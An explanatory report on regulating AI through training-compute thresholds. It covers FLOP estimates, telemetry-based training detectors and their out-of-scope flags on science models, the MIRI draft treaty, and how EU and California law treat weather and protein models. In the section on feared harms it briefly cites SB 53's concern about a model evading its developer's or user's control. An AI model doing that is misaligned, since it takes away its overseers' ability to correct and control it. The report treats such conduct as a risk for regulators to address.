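# Training of large scientific models under hardware-based AI rules: detection, scope and the means of telling them from general-purpose models

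## Why a science model's training run is a correct detection

Some governments regulate AI models partly through compute thresholds, which are amounts of training computation above which a rule applies. Developers train a large model by running many specialised chips for weeks or months, and the arithmetic those chips do is easier to measure than the finished model's abilities. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks) poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations from October 2023 until it was revoked in January 2025.

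Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, and have no independent technical means of checking them. Researchers have therefore proposed getting evidence from the chips, using devices or software that can detect when a chip is training a model.

Weather centres, drug companies and university laboratories train models of the atmosphere, proteins, genomes and crystals on the same chips, and by the same procedure, that developers use for language models. A device that reports "training" during one of these runs is therefore correct. Whether a rule on large-scale training should apply to the run is a separate question.

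### The training step

A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers, its parameters. A training run starts with parameters that are mostly random and repeats one short cycle, often hundreds of thousands of times. *A Runtime-Based Computational Performance Predictor for Deep Neural Network Training* (2021) describes the cycle in general terms, and it has three parts:

1. In the forward pass, the chip runs a batch of examples through the model to get predictions. Comparing these with the right answers gives a single number for how wrong they were, the loss.
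2. In the backward pass, the chip works back through the same calculation and finds, for every parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. These values are the gradients.
3. In the optimiser update, an algorithm such as Adam uses the gradients to shift each parameter a little, so that the next predictions come out better.

Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, takes only the forward pass. The parameters stay as they are.

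GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, is a good test of whether this description fits science models because it differs so much from a chatbot. In *GraphCast*, Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) fed the model two snapshots of the global atmosphere taken six hours apart and had it predict the next one. The loss was the squared difference between its prediction and the historical record, weighted by variable, altitude and area. They computed gradients by standard backpropagation and applied them with AdamW, a close relative of Adam, in 311,000 updates. In the last 11,000, the model had to forecast several steps ahead from its own output, up to three days, and backpropagation ran through the whole chain of forecasts. Training took about four weeks on 32 of Google's TPU chips.

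A protein language model goes through the same cycle with different data. A protein is a string of amino acids, which biologists write as letters from a 20-letter alphabet. Developers typically hide some of the letters, have the model predict them, and compute the loss from the probability it gave to the correct ones. A chatbot is trained on text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Developers then train it further on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers, and this stage also consists of optimiser updates. The three models differ in their data, their loss and the way their layers fit together, but in each case the chip is training a model.

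### Counting the operations

The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal fractions. This total is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, which has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, the chip would perform 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week.

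There are two standard ways to estimate the total. For a dense transformer, the design behind most language models, with every parameter in use for every token, it is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The 6 is the number of FLOP that training takes per parameter per token. The forward pass takes 2, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as much, or 4, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains, because it computes how the loss depends on each layer's parameters and on its inputs, and each of those computations takes about as much work as the forward pass. The optimiser update is small enough to ignore, since it happens once per batch and a batch holds many tokens. The Commission treats 10²³ FLOP as typical for a model with one billion parameters and a large amount of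 training data. By the formula, that amount of data is about 17 trillion tokens.

The other estimate starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that chips reach. It is always below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts typical utilisation for large distributed runs at 30–50%. It estimates that training OpenAI's image model ImageGPT took 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, based on 2,500 days of V100 chip time at a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second and 30% utilisation.

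The parameter formula works well for a transformer protein language model, whose tokens are amino acids. It fails for weather models and for graph networks generally (networks that pass information between connected points), and GraphCast is both. One problem is that nothing in the data corresponds to a token. A language model handles each token as a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. *Defining Foundation Models for Computational Science* (Choi, Kim et al., 2025) points out that a single sample in computational science can hold millions of values or more. One GraphCast snapshot covers 1,038,240 grid points and holds about 236 million values. If the snapshot counts as one token, the formula gives about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for the whole training run, which a single A100 could do in under a minute. Counting each grid point as a token makes the result about a million times larger.

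The grid-point version isn't right either, because GraphCast reuses its 36.7 million parameters. Going by the published layer sizes, roughly four fifths of them are in a 16-layer block that works on a coarser mesh of 40,962 points joined by 327,660 links. Each layer of the block applies one set of parameters to every link and another to every point, so one forward pass can use a single parameter hundreds of thousands of times. Epoch AI states that the parameter rule holds only where the model does not share parameters across its inputs.

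The hardware formula needs none of this information. Each TPU has a peak of about 275 trillion FLOP per second, so 32 chips running for four weeks could have done at most 2 × 10²² FLOP, or about 6 × 10²¹ at 30% utilisation. Even the lower figure is probably too high, because adding up the operations layer by layer gives something nearer 10²¹, which would mean that the chips ran at around 5% of peak. The hardware formula can therefore be off by several times when utilisation is a guess. But an outside party who knows only how many chips ran and for how long can apply it to any model, which is a big advantage for checking a compute threshold.

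### Hardware-enabled mechanisms and training detectors

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature in or attached to an AI chip that reports or limits what the chip does. Ansari's survey sorts 20 hardware-level measures into those that monitor, verify a claim or enforce a limit, and rates how close each one is to use. Cloud companies already record who used how many chips and for how long, for billing. A tamper-proof meter that counts FLOP on the chip has yet to be developed. Ansari cites an estimate that this would take 18 months to four years, and that it would be four more years before enough chips carried the meter.

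A training detector sits somewhere in between. It is a classifier that decides, from measurements of a chip's physical state, whether the chip is training a model. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built one from nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide:

- how busy the processor and the memory are, and how much memory is in use
- power draw and temperature
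- the speeds of two internal clocks
- data traffic into and out of the chip

Their software takes these readings once a second and summarises them over windows of about 30 seconds, using measures such as average power or how regularly a pattern repeats. A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees that vote, then uses the summaries to estimate the probability that the chip is training. Whoever runs the detector chooses the cut-off. A regulator looking for hidden runs might set it low and accept more false alarms, while a cloud company that doesn't want to bother its customers would set it higher. The classifier was right about 98% of the time on their own collection of jobs.

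It can work at all because the backward pass is expensive. For the same amount of data, training takes about three times the computation of inference, and the extra work uses energy. When many chips train one model together they also have to exchange gradients, which produces traffic of a recognisable kind. All of this applies to a weather model as much as to a chatbot. (GraphCast itself ran on TPUs, which this particular detector cannot read, but plenty of science models run on Nvidia chips.)

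Readings of this sort, known as telemetry, do not reveal the data, the parameters or the code. Rahman and Tajdari rightly count that as a strength, because a company can accept monitoring without handing over its secrets. But the readings also contain no direct information about the model's subject, so any sign of it would have to come indirectly from the pattern of power, memory and traffic.

The detector also depends on hardware-enabled mechanisms to protect its readings. An operator who controls the machine could forge them, so Rahman and Tajdari assume three protections: a way of reading the counters that the operator cannot tamper with, a hardware-based signature on the readings in transit, and a check at start-up that nobody has replaced the monitoring software.

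As of late 2026, training detectors are research proposals. The chip legislation furthest into public debate in the United States, the Chip Security Act, is meant to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China. Legislators were still negotiating the bill in November 2026 as a possible part of the annual defence act. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the methods in the draft as facility inspections, company statements, or signals from the chip that reveal its location. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes committee text that calls for reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. A chip could pass all of these checks regardless of whether it was used for training or what model it trained.

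### Ten flagged jobs

Anyone who receives a detector's report has to establish whether the chip was training a model and whether the rule covers that training run. In one example from the Commission's guidelines, the answer to the first question is yes and the answer to the second is no. A developer uses 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model specifically on weather patterns or physical systems. That is ten times the amount above which the Commission would normally consider a language model general-purpose. But if the model can do only that narrow set of tasks, and cannot generate text, speech, or images and video from text, the Commission does not consider it general-purpose, and the Act's obligations for general-purpose models do not apply.

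Suppose a rule covers only large training runs of general-purpose models. Over a month, a detector flags ten large jobs as training.

| Flagged jobs | Number | Training? | Covered by the rule? | Kind of result | Flags left with a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate simulations | 2 | No | No | False positive | 0 |
| Weather, protein and materials models | 3 | Yes | No | Out-of-scope detection | 3 |
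| Language models | 5 | Yes | Yes | Correct and in scope | 5 |
| All | 10 | 8 | 5 | | 8 |

The two climate simulations are false positives. A conventional simulation solves the equations of physics step by step. It keeps chips busy and draws a lot of power for long periods, and Ansari notes that power monitoring alone cannot distinguish such work from AI training. But the simulation has no parameters to learn and no optimiser update, and a better detector could pick up that physical difference. With more signals and more examples, engineers can hope to eliminate both errors.

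The three science models are out-of-scope detections, which are correct reports of training on runs that the rule does not cover. Better detection of training won't remove them. Raising the cut-off won't either, because a weather model in training should get a high probability, and a better detector will give it a higher one. If the flags consist of L language-model runs, S science runs and F false positives, the share that point to a run the rule covers is L / (L + S + F). Perfecting the detector only reduces F to zero, which in the example raises the share from 5 in 10 to 5 in 8.

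Improving the detector can even increase the number of out-of-scope detections. Suppose the original detector had also missed the training run of a large genome model. A perfect detector would catch it, and the regulator would have four science runs to look into instead of three.

Someone who counts the science models as mistakes would score this detector at 5 out of 10, although it was right about training 8 times out of 10, and might then send engineers to fix a part that works. Resolving an out-of-scope detection requires either other evidence about what the run was for or a change in the rule. If the regulator rewrote the rule to cover every training run above a certain size, the three science runs would be in scope without any change to the detector or to the runs.

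There are three main positions on which rule to choose. One is to count every large run, whatever its subject, and sort out the harmless ones afterwards. Heim and Koessler argue that compute works best as a first filter for general-purpose models, and this position extends their argument to science models. Another is to leave specialised science models out, as the Commission does with its weather model. The third is to hold some science models, chiefly in biology, to a stricter rule than language models, on the grounds that some fairly small models could help someone cause great harm.

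## The case for counting every large training run whatever its subject

If a rule counts every large training run, whatever its subject, then whoever receives a detector's report of a job flagged as training only needs to find out how much computation the job used.

The people who come closest to this position were mostly trying to catch dangerous general-purpose models, not weather models. They settled on measuring the computation used in training, which happens to ignore the model's subject. They like this measure partly because outsiders can check it. Heim and Koessler point out that a cloud company can check how much computation a customer used without seeing the model's design or training data. Confirming that a run was about proteins would mean looking at material that a drug company, say, has good reasons to keep private.

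Large runs also cost so much that developers plan them in detail and can estimate their total computation before they start, whereas nobody can test what a model can do until it exists.

The measure also gives developers no reason to mislabel a run. If a rule exempted science models, the developer of a language model would gain by calling it a protein model, and telemetry would not directly expose the lie. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) describes a loophole of this kind in Executive Order 14110. The order set a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold, and a developer could escape the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the total. Hooker is a critic of compute thresholds, but this point supports using a single threshold for all subjects,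 since the mix of data would then make no difference. A developer could still stay under a single threshold by using less computation, but Heim and Koessler answer that, with the same algorithms, this generally produces a less capable model, which also lowers the risk.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler call training computation a very crude proxy for risk because the two are linked only by a chain of three loose correlations. More training computation tends to lower a general-purpose model's loss, lower loss tends to go with greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to go with greater risk, both because people can misuse the model for worse things and because they rely on it more.

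Heim and Koessler want a threshold to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. Crossing it should mainly require the developer to notify the government, test the model and assess its risks. The results then determine which safety measures the developer must take, and the developer can drop any precaution that proves unnecessary. Regulators in other fields already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and studies the risk more thoroughly only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. Heim and Koessler add that, all else equal, the stricter the duty, the higher the threshold should be.

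A large weather model could pass through such a filter quickly. Its developer would report the run, show that the model only forecasts weather, and have no further obligations. Reviewers would consider the run's subject, so the detector would never need to identify it.

This extends an argument that Heim and Koessler make for general-purpose models. In a short discussion of specialised models, they write that a compute threshold makes sense in a field only if computation and risk are strongly related there. It is hard to see how they would be related for weather models, since a better forecast isn't a more dangerous one. That part of the argument therefore doesn't carry over, and the case for counting weather models has to rest on the practical grounds that a rule that leaves them out is harder to check and easier to cheat.

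### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed rule of this kind is in a draft treaty from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to lead to catastrophe. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt such a treaty.

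The draft sorts training runs by computation alone.

| Training computation | Rule | Drafters' reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban | Slightly below models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10²⁴; below the level at which they expected danger from the algorithms of the time; leaves a buffer for better algorithms |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Ban | 50 to 100 existing models were already above 10²⁴, many with parameters that anyone can download; governments cannot stop people using these models but can stop large modifications |
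| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring | Hobbyists would not get this far by accident; models at the 10²² scale had so far appeared innocuous; monitoring would show whether algorithms were improving despite the restrictions |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring | |

Post-training is further training of a model after its main run. The draft also counts any training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training.

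The training thresholds work together with a limit on hardware, under which any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (together about $500,000 in 2025) would have to sit in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the upper one of 10²⁴. Someone with unmonitored chips could therefore exceed the lower threshold undetected, but would find it impractical to reach the upper one.

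These thresholds are low because the drafters don't know where the danger begins. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compares AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog, where it is sensible to brake early. Algorithms are also improving, and the drafters cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP two years from now would match one of 9 × 10²⁴ today. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods.

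Other treaty proposals set thresholds in a similar range. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed several and found thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, generally lower than those in national and EU rules.

For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI draft removes much of the privacy that made computation attractive as a measure. Before the run starts, the developer must give the treaty's technical body an estimate of its size and access to all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve the run in writing and check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if it sees worrying abilities. Safeguards include supervised, logged access to the data and a ban on inspectors taking storage devices away. Even so, a drug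 company training a protein model of this size would have to show its data to representatives of two governments.

### What the draft allows for science models

The draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters using gradients or other search and learning methods. This definition doesn't depend on the subject, so the training limits cover a model of the atmosphere or of crystals as well as a chatbot. Under the draft, unauthorised development that breaks the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Read literally, that provision would include an oversized materials model.

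Article IV lets the technical body authorise exceptions at its discretion, but does not mention science. Exceptions can cover activities such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, and anything else that the body's head, the Director-General, considers safe. The United States and China can each veto an exception. An exception may permit a run above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Some protein models might qualify as medical technology, but a weather or materials model would need the Director-General to judge it safe.

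Article VIII names drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling as research and development that is "permitted and encouraged" so long as it does not advance general cognitive abilities. But Article VIII is about which research the treaty restricts, and the training limits have their own article with its own procedure for exceptions. The more natural reading is therefore that permission to develop a climate model does not include permission to train it at any size, though someone could argue that it does. On that reading, a climate laboratory could study forecasting methods freely but would still need approval for a run above 10²² FLOP and a special exception for one above 10²⁴. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account of the draft, also separates the two matters. It lists scientific discovery among the permitted kinds of research, while its examples of specialised training runs that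 the technical body may authorise are "narrow safety or medical purposes".

The EU's exclusion of narrow models could exempt a weather model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the MIRI draft would make the same model illegal unless the technical body made an exception.

Exceptions also bring back the incentive to mislabel models, since a developer has a reason to describe a model as medical once the technical body exempts medical models. Under the draft, inspectors could check for this because they would see the code and the data, but they would then be judging the run's subject, which plays no part in selecting runs for examination.

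### The burden on harmless research

The main objection to a flat rule is that it burdens people whose models nobody fears. The size of that burden depends heavily on the threshold. Heim and Koessler see an advantage in computation tracking cost, because a high threshold affects only developers with plenty of money. They estimate that chip rental costs about $70 million for a run of 10²⁶ operations and $7 million for one of 10²⁵. Scaling their figures down gives roughly $700,000 for 10²⁴ and $7,000 for 10²². A university group can afford $7,000, and MIRI itself notes that 16 H100s is about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. At the bottom of the monitored range, the rule therefore affects small research groups too.

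One reply is to set the threshold higher, which works well for a government mainly worried about the largest models. At the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in Executive Order 14110, a rule that covers every subject would burden science very little, since science models have generally used far less computation than the largest language models. Heim and Koessler accept that a threshold this high may miss some risky models, whereas one below the current frontier is the most likely to catch harmless ones.

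Raising the threshold for the ban in MIRI's draft treaty to 10²⁵ FLOP would make room for large weather models, but it would also permit language models larger than DeepSeek-V3, which the treaty is meant to stop. Waiting would not help either, because better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold over time.

Another reply is to keep the threshold where it is and make the duties light. Scholefield and colleagues go some way towards this by proposing a treaty with audits above its threshold and a power to pause development if the risks are unacceptable, but no automatic ban. The MIRI draft could use the presumption of approval to lighten its duties between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. For example, the technical body could accept a short notification for most science runs and send inspectors only where something looked odd.

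The drafters want inspectors to read the code partly to find out whether anyone has invented a better training method. Under lighter treatment, inspectors could miss such a method in a science run, and one developed on protein data might work on text as well. If only science runs got the lighter treatment, developers would again have a reason to mislabel other runs as science.

Above 10²⁴ FLOP the rule is a ban, so there are no duties to lighten. A regime that bans training above a low threshold must either give up some large science models or consider what they are for. The MIRI draft leaves that choice to the technical body, case by case. The ban also goes against Heim and Koessler's principle that stricter duties call for higher thresholds, so its drafters cannot defend it as a first filter. They argue from the stakes instead, conceding that the treaty would forgo some beneficial AI but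 holding that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify it. Someone who accepts that estimate will probably see a delayed materials model as a small loss, but someone who thinks the risk is far lower has little reason to accept a ban that covers such models.

### Hooker's criticism of FLOP as a measure of risk

Hooker's objection applies even to the language models that thresholds were designed for. She argues that the link between computation and risk is too uncertain, and changing too fast, to support a fixed legal threshold. Small models now often beat much larger ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Scaling laws, the statistical regularities behind the argument for thresholds, predict a model's loss in its main training run much better than they predict what it will be able to do. Developers can also improve a finished model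 with techniques that add little or nothing to the computation counted, such as letting it reason at length before answering. Hooker cites an estimate that such techniques can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training computation would.

She also argues that one number cannot suit every kind of model. Models for biology and computer code typically need less computation than general language models, while a model that serves many languages needs more, because the languages share its capacity. A single threshold can cover a multilingual model that poses no special danger and miss a small biological model that does. Separate thresholds for each field would fix this in principle, but regulators would have to set each one correctly, and developers could exploit the boundaries between fields, as with the 50% loophole.

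Heim and Koessler reply to Hooker directly. They agree that computation is a crude proxy, but say she overlooks that a threshold is meant as a first filter, which can catch harmless models because the review that follows will clear them. This is a good answer for a weather model above the threshold, but it doesn't address a dangerous model below it, which would never be reviewed. They leave such models partly to other regulation, and are unsure whether a separate threshold for biology would work.

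They also doubted that improvements after the main training run would let a model skip several generations of growth in computation. That doubt looks less justified than it did in 2024. A year later, Scher and colleagues saw early signs of a shift in OpenAI's o-series, models that improve when they use more computation to answer a question.

Since no review follows MIRI's ban, MIRI needs a different answer to Hooker, and it has a partial one. MIRI would prefer to limit models by ability, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so the draft uses computation as the available proxy. To try to keep that proxy reliable, the draft restricts research on algorithms, sets a separate limit on post-training, and has models from the monitored range tested to see whether the thresholds need to change. It also closes one of the measurement gaps Hooker criticizes. Chips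 can do arithmetic at different levels of precision, so developers must count either the raw operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. None of this deals with the differences between kinds of model, and the ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP for both a crystal model and a chatbot.

Hooker proposes dropping the fixed threshold. Regulators would instead look each year at the top 5 to 10% of models, ranked on an index that combines computation with other measures, such as tests for particular dangers. They could rank general-purpose and specialised models separately, so that a biological model would be compared with its peers. This is fairer across fields, but it loses most of the appeal of a subject-blind rule. Someone would have to decide which group each model belongs to, and developers would have a reason to argue for the more convenient one. The tests also could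 not be run until the model existed, so an inspector watching a run in progress could not use the full index to decide whether to stop it.

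## The case for leaving specialised science models out

Someone who wants to exempt science models usually starts from the harms that people fear from AI. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on the largest AI models known as SB 53, contains a fairly precise list. It is concerned with incidents in which a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, by doing one of the following:

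- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The argument for leaving specialised science models out is that the danger comes from broad ability, so a rule should cover only the models that have it. Cyberattacks and escapes from control require a model that can write code, plan and react to people, and a novice seeking help with a weapon would mostly want a model that can answer questions. A weather model produces numbers for temperature, wind and pressure, and can do none of these things. Biology is a difficulty for this argument because a model that handles only proteins or genomes might still help with a weapon, which is why Executive Order 14110 gave biological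 models a lower threshold.

The duties also fit science models badly. In the EU, developers of general-purpose models must document them for the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's reasons for these duties are that companies build a variety of products on such models and that the training data often includes copyrighted text and images. Weather records raise few copyright questions, and people mostly use weather models for forecasts. Legislators also want more of this work. In the opening findings of SB 53, California's legislators named wildfire forecasting and climate science among the benefits of AI.

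The EU and the three US states with laws on frontier (leading-edge) models all take some form of this position, but they define broad ability differently.

### The Commission's test

Besides competence at a wide range of tasks, the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model requires "significant generality" and the ability to go into many kinds of product. That gives a developer no practical way to check a particular model. The Commission decided that nobody could write a complete list of the abilities such a model must have, so its guidelines of July 2025 use an indicator that is easier to check and then allow for exceptions. A developer has to answer three questions:

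1. Did training take more than 10²³ FLOP?
2. Can the model generate language, as text or audio, or else images or video from text?
3. Can the model in fact perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently?

The Commission starts by assuming that a model is general-purpose if it meets both the compute and output criteria, and that it isn't if it fails either. The range of tasks the model can actually perform overrides either assumption where they conflict, though the Commission expects this only in exceptional cases.

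The law firm Freshfields points out that the draft guidelines had a compute figure of 10²² FLOP. The Commission raised it to 10²³ because its examples below that level came from academic groups and non-profits that had trained models purely for research, and it did not consider those models representative of the ones the Act should cover. The higher figure therefore already leaves out small research models, whatever their subject.

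Whether the rules cover a large science model depends mostly on what it outputs. The Commission singles out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and considers that no other modality (type of data a model handles) gives them such a wide range of abilities. It accepts that image and video generators are usually narrower, but includes them because they can produce such varied pictures.

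This reasoning has considerable merit. People put nearly every kind of intellectual work into words, so a model that gets better at predicting text has to learn something about law, chemistry and programming. Predicting atmospheric records does not similarly require a model to learn about anything except the atmosphere.

In the Commission's examples, the override only excludes models and never classifies a model without language as general. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that only transcribes speech generates text and passes the compute threshold, but it falls outside because transcription is a narrow task. The same applies to models that only read text aloud, sharpen images, fill in damaged parts of pictures or compose songs.

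The examples don't settle how to count tasks either. An image generator can qualify as general-purpose because its pictures are so varied, but a music generator counts as narrow if it can only make music, even though its songs may be just as varied. A protein-design model also produces very varied output within one field, so its classification depends on which of these it resembles.

### A weather model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP

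The Commission's weather model meets the compute criterion but not the output criterion, so the starting assumption is that it is not general-purpose. Its narrow range of tasks confirms this.

The presumption of systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP applies only to general-purpose models, so a narrow weather model could be trained with 10²⁶ FLOP and still fall outside it.

Adding some language would not necessarily change the result either. Suppose the developer also trained the model to write its forecasts in words. The answer to the question about output would become yes, so the model would be presumed in scope. But if it could write only forecasts, it would still be narrow, like the transcription model, and the override would take it out again. It would stay in scope only if it could also do a wide range of other things.

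### A protein language model

ESM3, a family of protein models from the company EvolutionaryScale, is a much harder case. It works with a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional structure and function together. A user supplies whatever is known about a protein, and the model fills in the rest. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) applied the Act and the guidelines to ESM3 and concluded that the EU does not currently regulate it in a meaningful way, though they think it should.

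Whether the model exceeds the compute threshold depends on the version. Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the smallest, which has 1.4 billion parameters and is free to download. Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, gives 10²⁴ for the largest, which has 98 billion. The parameter formula supports Hopkins. To use about 10²⁴ FLOP, the small model would have needed 127 trillion tokens, or about 165 passes through the 771 billion tokens of training data, whereas the large model would have needed fewer than three passes. One pass takes the small model only about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, so it very probably falls below the threshold. That leaves the largest version, which exceeds the threshold by a factor of ten.

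An amino-acid sequence is text in the most literal sense, because it is a string of letters that ESM3 splits into tokens much as a chatbot splits a sentence. The Commission's criterion does not specify human language, and the Commission counts computer code as text. Hopkins argues that a protein model therefore already generates language, and that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, only has to confirm it. She notes that Nvidia has described Evo 2, a model of DNA, as using the "language of life".

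The Commission's reasons for choosing language, however, support leaving specialised science models out. Its criterion is about generating language, of which text is one form, so a string of letters doesn't automatically qualify. Hopkins and Qureshi et al. both describe ESM3 as storing knowledge about proteins and reasoning over it. They may be right, but the Commission's claim was that language gives a model an unusually wide range of abilities, and ESM3 can't summarise a contract. Code fits that claim far better, since a program can do almost anything a computer can.

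ESM3 handles a little human language, because users can prompt it with keywords for a protein's function, but accepting a few keywords is far from being able to communicate. Qureshi and colleagues mention these keywords, but also write that the model receives no human-language input at any stage.

One passage in Annex XIII of the Act does mention biology. The annex lists criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and it gives biological sequences as an example of a type of input or output. Qureshi and colleagues take this as a sign that legislators were thinking of biological risks. It doesn't help much with the meaning of "text", because the annex applies only to models that already count as general-purpose, and the example would fit a language model that could also read DNA.

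A protein model that fails the language criterion could still count as general-purpose under the override. ESM3 can generate new sequences, predict structures, find sequences that fold into a given structure, annotate functions and refine a design over repeated rounds. These could be a wide range of distinct tasks or several versions of one task, depending on whether generality within a single field is enough. Neither the Act nor the guidelines settle that question.

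The Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, can support either reading. According to Recital 98, models with at least a billion parameters that learn from a large amount of data by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data from other parts) should count as general. Every version of ESM3 meets that size threshold. But taken alone, that recital would also make a large enough weather model general-purpose, which the Commission rejects. Recital 99 gives text, audio, images and video as examples of flexible content, and Qureshi and colleagues infer that legislators had human language in mind. They also see a close match between ESM3 and the "physical systems" in the Commission's weather example.

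Hopkins would also extend the override to narrow biological models because people can chain them together, using one to write a viral genome and another to predict how dangerous the virus would be. This seems too broad, since almost any model can be part of a larger system. People routinely feed weather forecasts into flood models, for example.

| Model | Over 10²³ FLOP? | Language, or images or video from text? | Wide range of tasks? | General-purpose? |
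|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on varied web text, 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes | Yes | Very likely | Very likely |
| Speech transcription model, 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Weather model, 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes | No | No | No |
| ESM3, largest version, about 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes | Disputed, probably no | Disputed | Unclear, probably no |
| ESM3, smallest version | Very probably no | Disputed, probably no | Disputed | Unclear, probably no |

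The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, so the answer for ESM3 could still change. The Commission could also remove the doubt by revising the guidelines, which Hopkins and Qureshi and colleagues all want it to do.

The Commission does not appear to have updated its guidelines in 2026. In late August its download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, still listed the documents from July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from July, dates the guidelines to April 2026 in one place and to 18 July 2026 in another. These dates are probably slips rather than signs of a new version, since the second is exactly a year after the real date and the reported threshold is the same 10²³ FLOP.

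The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, but the changes that Mayer Brown lists mostly concern high-risk uses of AI and leave the definition of a general-purpose model unchanged. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission had not yet requested technical standards for general-purpose models either. The uncertainty has also become more expensive, because since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

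### Foundation models in US law

SB 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A foundation model must be "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". None of these three conditions mentions language.

A weather model does not meet the design condition, because its developer built it to forecast the weather. Its data might count as broad, since the records cover the whole planet over decades, but a model must meet every condition. The status of a protein model is again less clear. If a company trained one on sequences from across the living world and intended it for many kinds of protein work, the model could arguably meet all of them. The bill does not define "broad", "generality" or "distinctive".

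Leaving specialised science models out makes no practical difference at present, because the size threshold of 10²⁶ operations is more than 90 times what the largest ESM3 model used. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports in its summary, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, that only a handful of models of any kind exceed the threshold, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The California Legislature accepted that foundation models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation, but its warning did not extend to narrow models.

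The EU and California approaches can give opposite results. A chatbot trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is very likely general-purpose in the EU but far too small to meet California's definition. A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on every kind of biological data, but no human language, might well meet California's definition, while the Commission would start by assuming that it is not general-purpose.

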